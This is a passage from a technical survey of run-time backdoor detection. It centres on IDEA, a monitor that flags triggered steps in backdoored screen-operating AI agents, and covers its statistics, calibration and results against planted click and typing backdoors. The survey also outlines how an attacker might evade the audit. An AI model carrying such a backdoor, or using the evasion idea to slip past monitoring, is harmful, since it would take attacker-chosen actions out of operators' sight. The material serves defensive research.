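S = medianₖ ‖z(h(x, I′ₖ)) − z(h₀)‖

Here x is the screenshot, I′ₖ is the k-th new instruction, and z rescales the state as in the distance check. A small S means the instruction has little influence. Trap on Text uses a similar idea but replaces the question with gibberish, whereas IDEA's new instructions give a clean agent a different task. If fewer than two of the new instructions pass a validity check, IDEA uses a typical value of S from clean steps.

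The audit also hides parts of the screenshot. Candidate regions come from the app's own list of interface elements, text recognition, gradient saliency and a fixed grid, and IDEA keeps the four that rank highest by saliency. For each region Rⱼ, it replaces the image tokens with those from a slightly blurred screenshot and measures

Eⱼ = ‖z(h₀) − z(h(x without Rⱼ, I))‖

where I is the original instruction. It uses the largest of these values, E. As in SentiNet, saliency only suggests where to look.

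An unusual but harmless state may also move a long way, so IDEA compares both effects with those on clean steps whose states are equally unusual. It fits regressions on clean steps that predict log(E + c) and log(S + c) from the length of the rescaled state, ‖z(h₀)‖, where c is a small constant. Then it computes

u = (log(E + c) − predicted value) / σ_E

v = (predicted value − log(S + c)) / σ_S

where σ_E and σ_S are the typical sizes of the prediction errors on clean steps. If u is positive, hiding a region had more effect than expected. If v is positive, changing the instruction had less. The final score is

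ρ = √( max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)² )

In one alarm caused by a patch, u was 4.40 and v was 5.54, which gave a score of 7.07 against a threshold of 0.64. In another, caused by a trigger spread over the whole screen, u was 5.00 and v was −1.73. The formula ignores negative values, so the score was 5.00, against a threshold of 0.84.

Kou and colleagues support IDEA with an argument about probabilities. Suppose a trigger gives the attacker's action a probability of at least 0.98 under every instruction. Changing the instruction can then shift the logarithm of that probability by at most log(1/0.98), or about 0.02. If hiding the trigger reduces the probability to 0.06, the logarithm falls by at least log(0.98/0.06), or about 2.8. But IDEA measures changes in the internal state instead of probabilities, and they acknowledge that a small change in one does not guarantee a small change in the other.

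### Split-conformal calibration

IDEA sets its threshold with split-conformal calibration, a general method for limiting how often a test flags ordinary data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the theory. The defender computes scores for n clean inputs that played no part in designing or fitting the score, sorts them from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the score at position

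⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. A new input causes an alarm if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 clean scores and a target of 1%, the position is ⌈100 × 0.99⌉ = 99, so the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. With only 98 clean scores, the formula gives position 99, which doesn't exist, so the test can never raise an alarm. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 clean scores, and a 0.5% target needs at least 199.

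This works for any score, however its values are distributed, whereas STRIP's original threshold relied on a normal curve that fitted some of the data badly. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) had already used conformal methods to detect backdoors in models that match images with captions.

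The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while a defender usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for continuous scores, the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 300 clean scores and a target of α = 1%, the average rate is just under 1%, but about 6% of calibration sets give a rate above 2%. The paper notes that the rate can quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 scores.

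The guarantee also holds only on average over all clean inputs, so a test can meet its target while flagging one kind of input very often. It no longer applies if the agent starts to encounter different kinds of screens from those in the calibration set. It also doesn't ensure that the test detects triggers, since a test that assigned random scores would satisfy it too.

IDEA's false alarms are in fact very uneven. Steps that skip the audit can never raise one. About 5% of clean steps reach the audit, and IDEA flags about one in seven of those:

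0.05 × 1/7 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Out of 10,000 clean steps, that means about 500 audits and 71 false alarms. If 15% of clean steps went to the audit because the apps were unusual, and IDEA still flagged one in seven of those, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.1%.

### Five attacks on a small agent

Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 13,603 steps, 10% of which carried a trigger. The agents performed the attacker's action on at least 98% of triggered steps and handled clean steps about as well as a clean agent.

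The Patch trigger makes the agent click a point the attacker chose. Popup shows a banner that the agent clicks, and Grounding makes it click an icon, much as in the attack by Ye and colleagues. TypeText makes the agent type the attacker's text. Adaptive-Blend covers the whole screenshot with a faint pattern.

To test IDEA, Kou and colleagues divided the clean steps by app in 20 different ways, so that no app appeared in both the calibration and the test data. These are the results with a 1% target, counting only triggered steps on which the agent followed the trigger:

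| Attack | Detected by IDEA | Detected by the distance check alone | IDEA's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Popup | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Grounding | 96.2% | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.7% |
| TypeText | 99.9% | 100% | 0.6% |

For the middle column, Kou and colleagues used a stricter cut-off so that the distance check alone would also have a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The distance check alone did as well as the full audit on every attack except Grounding, where triggered states look much more like clean ones. Most of IDEA's gain on Grounding came from changing the instruction, which moved triggered states far less than it moved equally unusual clean ones.

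Adaptive-Blend reverses this pattern. Its training data paired triggered screenshots with other instructions and the correct actions for them, so a new instruction could override the trigger. Only 19% of its triggered steps had a positive v, but 99.6% had a positive u. IDEA needs both measurements, since u alone detected only 43.5% of Grounding steps and v alone only 17.8% of Adaptive-Blend steps. Adding u and v detected only 48.5% of Adaptive-Blend steps, because a negative v cancelled part of a positive u.

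The measured false-alarm rates were below 1% partly because of rounding in the threshold formula. With 250 clean scores, for example, the expected rate is 2/251, or 0.8%. In the worst of the 20 divisions, IDEA flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. The pooled results include 6,255 clean test steps, but only 1,526 are distinct. When Kou and colleagues allowed for this repetition by resampling whole apps, the upper end of the 95% interval reached 1.21%.

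With a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per step, about 13% of 20-step tasks would have at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. They probably cluster in apps with unusual screens, though.

IDEA was much less reliable at a stricter target of 0.5%. Detection fell to 70.2% for Grounding and 56.9% for Adaptive-Blend, while the distance check alone caught 71.3% of Adaptive-Blend steps. At that target, the threshold depends on only one or two calibration scores, and Kou and colleagues claim detection only at the 1% target. IDEA also needs clean data beyond the minimum of 99 scores, because it uses half of its calibration steps to set the distance cut-off and fit the regressions. It caught 71.5% of Adaptive-Blend steps with 200 calibration steps in total and 88.3% with 400.

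### Unusual screens without an attack

Kou and colleagues also showed triggers to a clean agent, and IDEA flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of those steps, close to its normal false-alarm rate. In another test, the TypeText trigger activated the backdoor in the Grounding agent because it contains the same icon that this agent had learned to click. The agent clicked the icon on 89.9% of steps with the trigger, so IDEA's alarms on 89.6% of these steps were not the failure they first appeared to be.

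IDEA's false alarm rate also stayed low, between 0.5% and 0.9%, when Kou and colleagues made six harmless changes to clean screenshots, such as adding noise, inverting the colours or inserting a banner. Apps missing from the agent's training data caused no more false alarms than the others.

However, the six changes did not send more steps to the audit, so they do not show what happens when a harmless screen strongly affects the agent's internal state. IDEA might confuse a full-screen warning that legitimately overrides the instruction with a trigger, because the audit detects only that one region dominates the decision or that the instruction has lost influence, and neither proves there is a backdoor.

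### Two models kept out of the design

Kou and colleagues chose the final score after seeing results on the five attacks, so these attacks are not an independent test of it. Their earlier score, log(E + c) − log(S + c), caught only 51.3% of Adaptive-Blend steps because a large S could cancel a large E. They kept trying new scores past the point where they had planned to stop, and they list the variants they rejected.

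They then fixed the formula and tested it on two backdoored models that they had not used while designing it. One was another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a new full-screen trigger made of repeating noise tiles. The other was OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a larger model built for operating screens, with the Grounding attack. The detection rates at a 1% target were:

| Score | New full-screen trigger | Grounding on the larger model |
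|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| Distance check alone | 99.8% | 30.1% |
| Earlier score | 22.8% | 94.8% |
| E alone | 98.5% | 11.6% |

IDEA's false-alarm rates were 0.9% and 0.8%. IDEA was not the best score on either model, but each of the other scores did badly on one of the two. A defender who does not know the trigger type would have reason to prefer IDEA, although two models are a small sample.

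Kou and colleagues' first attempt with the full-screen trigger failed because they forgot to resize the screenshots as they had in training, and the agent ignored the trigger on all 1,000 steps. They repeated the experiment once with resized screenshots, under conditions they had set in advance.

### Locating the trigger

Each alarm includes the region that had the largest effect. The centre of this region lay inside the trigger in 86.2% of correct Patch alarms, 91.0% of Grounding alarms and 99.3% of Popup alarms, but in only 49.4% of TypeText alarms. The measure is meaningless for Adaptive-Blend because the trigger covers the whole screen.

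The region's outline was less accurate. The overlap between the region and the trigger (shared area divided by total area) exceeded half in 67.3% of Patch alarms, 13.8% of Grounding alarms and no Popup alarms. The region can show a person where to look, but it would be a poor guide for a method like Februus, which cuts out the trigger.

Saliency was still useful for choosing the regions. Using only the most salient region instead of four barely changed detection on four of the attacks, and on Grounding the region's centre fell inside the trigger slightly more often, in 94.5% of alarms. Detection of Adaptive-Blend, however, fell from 89.8% to 82.7%. A plain 4-by-4 grid, which uses no saliency, caught 96.9% of Adaptive-Blend steps but only 90.6% of Grounding steps, and it rarely located the Grounding trigger.

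### Running time

An ordinary agent step took about 0.65 seconds on one graphics card. The distance check added 0.034 seconds, and the audit, when needed, added another 0.79. IDEA skipped the audit on most clean steps, so the average clean step took 9% to 10% longer than it would have without IDEA. A triggered step took about 1.4 seconds, roughly twice as long as an ordinary step, and every step would have taken about that long if IDEA had audited them all.

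TeCo, which reruns the agent on many corrupted screenshots, took 13 to 15 seconds per clean step.

### Older tests on the same agents

Kou and colleagues adapted several image-classifier tests to agents. In the main comparison, TeCo detected at most 0.6% of triggered steps for any attack, and IBD-PSC, which amplifies the model's normalisation layers, detected at most 2.6%. IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.025 for TypeText, so it nearly always gave clean steps higher suspicion scores than triggered ones.

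The results for STRIP and SCALE-UP come from a separate protocol, so ranking them against the other tests would be misleading. Kou and colleagues set a threshold for each agent from 1,000 clean steps and tested on one fixed split of the data. They also counted every triggered step, including those where the agent ignored the trigger.

The STRIP test blended each screenshot with ten clean ones and measured the entropy over nine types of action, such as clicking or typing. It caught 93.7% of Patch steps with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but only 16.9% of Grounding steps, 5.8% of Adaptive-Blend steps, 3.1% of Popup steps and no TypeText steps. The choice of score may partly explain the misses, since a click in the wrong place is still a click and can have the same entropy as a correct one.

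SCALE-UP raised no alarms. It scored each step by the average agreement between the original action and the actions for four brightened screenshots. So many clean steps tied at the maximum score that the threshold was set there, and no score could exceed it. An earlier experiment broke such ties with tiny random noise, and SCALE-UP still caught at most 0.9% of triggered steps. But that experiment scored steps by the share of actions that changed, whereas SCALE-UP normally treats unchanged outputs as suspicious, so the low detection rate is weak evidence about the original method.

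Kou and colleagues also asked each backdoored agent whether the screenshot or its own proposed action looked suspicious. This caught 48.1% of steps for the Popup attack and at most 2.8% for each of the other attacks.

### Larger models and informed attackers

Most of the evidence for IDEA comes from one 3-billion-parameter model. Kou and colleagues tested the Patch attack on three 7-billion-parameter models, but separated calibration and test data less strictly. False-alarm rates ranged from 1.2% to 2.3%, above the 1% target. On one of these models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, IDEA caught 92.1% of triggered steps, while the distance check alone caught all of them. The regressions seem to have fitted this model less well, and 9.6% of its clean steps reached the audit instead of about 5%. All three models are based on earlier Qwen models, so IDEA may behave differently on other families.

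To evade IDEA, an attacker would need to keep both the effect of changing the instruction and the effect of hiding any screen region within their normal ranges. Adaptive-Blend keeps only the first within range. Kou and colleagues have not tested an attack trained to do both, and they do not claim that IDEA would catch one. A backdoor like the one in *AdapAction* might already weaken the instruction signal, because its malicious action depends on the instruction, so it could change when IDEA replaces that instruction.

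## False-alarm rates compared

The table below compares the main results. "Preset" means the researchers chose a false-alarm rate and derived the threshold from it. "Measured" means they counted how many clean inputs the test flagged.

| Test and task | False alarms | Detection | Basis of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, faces | 0.3% | 99.2% | Measured |
| SentiNet, road signs | 13.1% | 85.1% | Measured |
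| STRIP, digits with a square | 1% | 98.15% | Preset |
| STRIP, CIFAR-10 with a small patch | 1% | 100% | Preset |
| Cognitive Distillation, CIFAR-10 | About 11–17% for most triggers | 44–100% for patches | Measured |
| SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | – | – | AUROC only (0.971 for patches, 0.918 for warps) |
| TeCo, CIFAR-10, seven triggers | 10–20% | 91–100% | Measured, with thresholds tuned on triggered images |
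| STRIP-ViTA, film reviews | 3% | 97.95% | Preset |
| RAP, five sets of texts | 0.7–1.6% | 98.6–100% | Target of 1%, then measured |
| UNMASK, text-writing models | 5% | 99.3% | Preset |
| CleanSight, questions about pictures | 1–7% | 97–100% | Target of 1%, then measured |
| BackdoorIDS, five image encoders | 17.4–28.4% | 82.8–97.0% | Measured |
| IDEA, phone agents | 0.6–0.8% | 89.8–100% | Target of 1%, then measured |

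X-GRAAD, SCOUT and Trap on Text are missing because their papers report how many attacks still succeed with the defence in place, not how many inputs the test flags.

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

STRIP appears to raise far fewer false alarms than BackdoorIDS, but Gao and colleagues chose STRIP's 1% false-alarm rate, while the figures for BackdoorIDS are counts of false alarms. The tests also used different models and triggers. In *RPP*, Lin and colleagues ran STRIP on slightly unbalanced CIFAR-10 data, and it caught 90.2% of patches and flagged 18.9% of clean images.

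TeCo's row has a different problem because Liu and colleagues chose its thresholds using triggered images, which a defender does not have. For each attack, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

The studies also count triggered inputs differently. STRIP's main results include all of them, whereas *SentiNet* counts only those that fooled the model. On the road signs, 134 of 145 triggered images fooled the model, and SentiNet caught 114 of those 134, or 85.1%. Its detection rate across all 145 could be as low as 78.6%. *IDEA* also leaves out triggered steps on which the agent ignored the trigger, which removes 142 of the 1,000 test steps for the TypeText attack and 92 for Grounding.

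Either rule is defensible. A failed attack does no harm, so missing it matters little, but a defender might still want to know that someone tried. The choice affects comparisons most when a trigger is unreliable.

Some rates are also based on very few false alarms. SentiNet's 0.3% for faces comes from one false alarm in 400 photographs, so the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 1.4%.

### How many alarms are real

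Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them triggered, and the test catches 97% of triggered inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 97 true alarms and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The same calculation for a rate of 0.1%, and for one close to SentiNet's on road signs, gives:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
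|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 1% | 97 | 9,999 | 0.96% |
| 13% | 97 | 129,987 | 0.07% |

The general formula is

share of real alarms = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on f. Raising d from 97% to 100% would add only three true alarms.

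The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms in this example to be real. None of the studies in the table tested enough clean inputs to support such a low rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean inputs with no alarms. The table also keeps detection at 97% throughout, although a stricter threshold usually misses more triggers.

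One attack in 10,000 inputs is an assumption. The share of attacks could be much higher if someone tries a trigger repeatedly on a little-used system. If one input in 100 contained a trigger, the test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 9,700 true alarms and 9,900 false ones per million inputs.

### What an operator can do with an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to block the input. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this blocks 9,999 legitimate inputs to stop 97 attacks. That might be acceptable on a website where users can submit another photograph. A self-driving car can't ignore a road sign, so it would need a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

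A second, different test could remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual clean image may set off both tests. If the second test also flagged 30% of the first test's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain. Repeating the same test helps even less, because whatever made the input look suspicious is still there.

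Combining results from several video frames can reduce false alarms. *SentiNet* describes tests on video of a banana, with and without a printed adversarial patch. SentiNet wrongly flagged 9.8% of the frames without the patch, but a majority vote over every ten frames gave the right result for the whole video. A sticker on a road sign would also stay in view across frames, so voting would not necessarily make the detector miss an attack.

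When IDEA flags an action, it passes the action and the suspicious screen region to a person. Kou and colleagues do not have IDEA correct the action by asking the model again, which is riskier because the compromised agent could repeat the backdoored behavior.

At two minutes per alarm, a human reviewer would need about 37 hours to check all the alarms in the example if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, 337 hours if it were 1%, and 4,336 hours (about two years of full-time work) if it were 13%.

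However, an operator may not need to review every alarm, because one confirmed trigger is enough to show that the model has a backdoor and should be withdrawn. If reviewers take alarms in random order, they will reach the first real one after about 11 alarms on average at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 103 at 1% and 1,327 at 13%. This assumes that they recognise a trigger when they see one, which they may not do if the trigger is a slight warp or a faint blend.

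### AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A test's AUROC can look good even if the test is useless at an acceptable false-alarm rate. In the agent experiments in *IDEA*, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.882 on the Adaptive-Blend trigger but caught only 0.6% of triggered steps at a false-alarm target of 1%. The same experiments include several other examples:

| Test | Attack | AUROC | Detection at a 1% target |
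|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | Adaptive-Blend | 0.882 | 0.6% |
| IBD-PSC | Popup | 0.895 | 2.6% |
| Cosine spectrum | Patch | 0.926 | 35.6% |
| Cosine spectrum | Popup | 0.925 | 61.2% |
| Distance check alone | Grounding | 0.989 | 53.2% |
| IDEA | Grounding | 0.991 | 96.2% |

The cosine spectrum and the distance check both score the agent's internal state. On Grounding, IDEA and the distance check differ by only 0.002 in AUROC but by 43 percentage points in detection rate.

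A test can have a high AUROC and still catch no triggered inputs at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 12% of clean inputs score higher than every triggered input, and the other 88% score lower than every triggered input. A random triggered input then scores higher than a random clean one 88% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.88. But any threshold low enough to catch a triggered input also flags at least 12% of clean inputs, so the test catches no triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

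There is a simple limit on what an AUROC can guarantee. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. If the detection rate is d at a false-alarm rate of α, the curve is no higher than d to the left of α and no higher than 1 to the right. The AUROC, A, is therefore at most α · d + (1 − α), which means

d ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / α

At a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees that the test detects at least 50% of triggered inputs, while an AUROC of 0.99 or lower doesn't guarantee that it detects any. Detection is often much better than this minimum, as on Grounding. Most of the AUROCs for SCALE-UP and TeCo are below 0.99, so they don't show whether either test would be usable at a 1% false-alarm rate.

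IDEA's own AUROC is also hard to interpret. The clean steps that skip the full audit all get the lowest possible score, so the AUROC mainly reflects the distance check. Kou and colleagues therefore compare tests by their detection rates at the target.

### A guarantee on false alarms

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a general way to set thresholds for run-time tests. It treats detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the same distribution as the defender's clean data, and the test raises an alarm if it rejects this hypothesis. The alternative is only that the input comes from a different distribution, because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like.

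The defender scores n clean inputs, chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and sets the threshold λ so that

share of clean scores at or below λ = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The last term is a safety margin for the difference between the clean sample and the full distribution. If future clean inputs come from the same distribution, the true false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. IDEA's split-conformal threshold gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the average rate over possible calibration sets. Lin and colleagues use similar conformal methods to derive a bound of α + 1/(n + 1) for *RPP*, so a 1% target with 99 clean scores gives a bound of 2%.

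The stronger guarantee requires a higher detection threshold. With Xian and colleagues' default of n = 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the safety margin is about 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee at most 5% false alarms, the defender has to set a threshold that flags only about 0.7% of the calibration inputs. If the target rate α is below 4.3%, the method uses the highest clean score as the threshold and gives no guarantee. Guaranteeing at most 1% would require more than 18,000 clean inputs.

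Much of this data requirement comes from the inequality in the proof, which holds for every possible threshold at once, although a defender needs only one. The beta distribution that Bates and colleagues derived for conformal tests gives a tighter bound for a single threshold. With 1,000 clean scores, setting the threshold at the fifth highest keeps the false-alarm rate below 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets. Even 299 clean scores are enough for the same guarantee if the threshold is the highest of them.

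Xian and colleagues found that false-alarm rates measured on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs closely followed the limits they had chosen. But their results are too coarse to check a limit of 1%, because the plots cover limits from 0% to 100% and the standard errors are reported only as below one percentage point.

### The most powerful rule

Xian and colleagues also looked for the rule with the highest detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. They point out that no one can prove anything about detection without assumptions about the triggered inputs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) goes further and concludes that under very general assumptions no detector can work against every attack, so a defender has to assume something about the data or the attacker.

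Xian and colleagues assume that clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and that the model is a linear classifier with weights θ. They also assume that the trigger adds the same vector γ to every input. The defender knows the length of γ but not its direction. Under these conditions, the most effective trigger has the same direction as θ, so a defender who can read the weights can work out the trigger.

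The best test then compares how probable the input z would be with and without the trigger. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The resulting score is proportional to

exp( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − (z − γ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − γ) )

Expanding the exponent gives 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ, and only the first term depends on the input. So the best test measures how far the input lies along the trigger direction, adjusted for how much clean inputs vary.

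Suppose clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger has a length of 3. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold along the trigger's direction is 2.33. Triggered inputs average 3 in that direction, so the test catches about 75% of them. With a trigger of length 1, it catches only about 9%, and no other test could do better at the same false-alarm rate.

Real networks aren't linear, and a defender can't identify the trigger from the weights. Xian and colleagues therefore measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from the average for clean inputs, using a Mahalanobis distance much like the one in IDEA's first check. They stabilise the covariance estimate by mixing it with a simpler matrix that treats all directions alike.

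This distance is no longer optimal in the theorem's sense, because it counts deviations in every direction. In the example with a trigger of length 3, a distance test in 100 dimensions would catch only about 5% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 75% for a test that uses the trigger's known direction. The method works as well as it does because real triggers often move a network's internal representation far.

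On CIFAR-10, the framework's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.0 for ten attacks. On traffic signs, it was 0.99 for six of these attacks but 0.71 for the source-specific trigger that Tang and colleagues designed. STRIP scored 0.51 on that trigger. The main comparison gives only AUROCs, even though the framework is designed to maximise detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Bounding misses instead

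*When Modalities Fail to Tango* presents CASCADE, which searches training data for poisoned pairs of images and captions. CASCADE limits misses instead of false alarms. Its null hypothesis is that a pair is poisoned, so wrongly rejecting that hypothesis means missing an attack.

CASCADE first collects the pairs whose image and caption disagree most and treats them as known poisoned examples. It then scores each uncertain pair by how much its caption differs from the captions in this reference set. With 99 reference pairs and a limit of 5%, it accepts a pair as clean only if at most four reference captions score at least as high. If a poisoned pair ranks like a random member of the reference set, CASCADE accepts it as clean at most 5% of the time.

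That condition may not hold, because CASCADE picks the most extreme pairs as its references. Some of these may be clean, and the less obvious poisoned pairs may differ from the references. The method relies on poisoned captions resembling each other, as they did in the experiments, where the attacker used template sentences about the same target.

The bound does not limit false alarms. When CASCADE caught every poisoned pair, it also flagged 5.79% of clean pairs on average. At the experiments' poisoning rate of 0.5%, a million pairs would include 5,000 poisoned ones, and CASCADE would discard them along with about 57,600 clean ones. Losing some ordinary training data usually does little harm, so limiting misses makes sense here. A run-time test usually can't limit misses this way, because the defender has no triggered inputs to use as a reference.

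### When a threshold stops working

A threshold that suits one dataset may be wrong for another. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed TeCo threshold of 1 and a threshold equal to the average score of a few clean images. These are the shares of images that TeCo classified correctly on convolutional networks, averaged over the attacks, with about as many triggered images as clean ones:

| Dataset | Fixed threshold of 1 | Average of 1 clean image | Average of 50 clean images |
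|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| German traffic signs | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 76.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The fixed threshold was better on the first two datasets and much worse on the others. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that TeCo needs no clean data, but the fixed threshold averaged 79% accuracy, which would be poor in a deployed system. Accuracy also combines misses with false alarms. If all the errors on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images were false alarms, TeCo would have flagged about 37% of clean images.

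A threshold may not transfer between models, even if they have the same architecture and process the same clean images. Liu and colleagues tuned a threshold on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor and applied it to models with six other backdoors. The false-alarm rate ranged from 10% to 21%, and the miss rate from 0.3% to 14%. On a traffic-sign model without a backdoor, thresholds from backdoored models flagged about 55% of clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest that this high rate could help a defender recognise a model without a backdoor. However, a defender who uses a threshold tuned on another model could also reject most of the inputs to a safe model.

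Setting the threshold on the model in use avoids this problem, but the clean inputs can still change. Suppose images from a new camera lowered the mean of STRIP's clean scores on CIFAR-10 from 0.97 to 0.67 without changing the spread. With the threshold that Gao and colleagues set for the small patch, the false-alarm rate would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Even if only 5% of inputs are of a new kind, and the test flags 20% of those, an overall rate of 1% almost doubles.

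A detector with too few calibration inputs can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. IDEA needs some of its clean steps to fit its score, so with 100 in total, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. With those 100 steps, it caught 78.2% of Adaptive-Blend steps, more than the 71.5% it caught with 200 calibration steps, probably because the threshold was looser.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between classes. If a test flags 8.2% of clean images in one of ten equally common classes and 0.2% in each of the others, its overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. A separate threshold for each predicted class would correct this, but each class would need its own calibration set. With the split-conformal rule and a target of 1%, each set needs at least 99 clean images, for a total of 4,257 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs and 19,800 for Tiny ImageNet.
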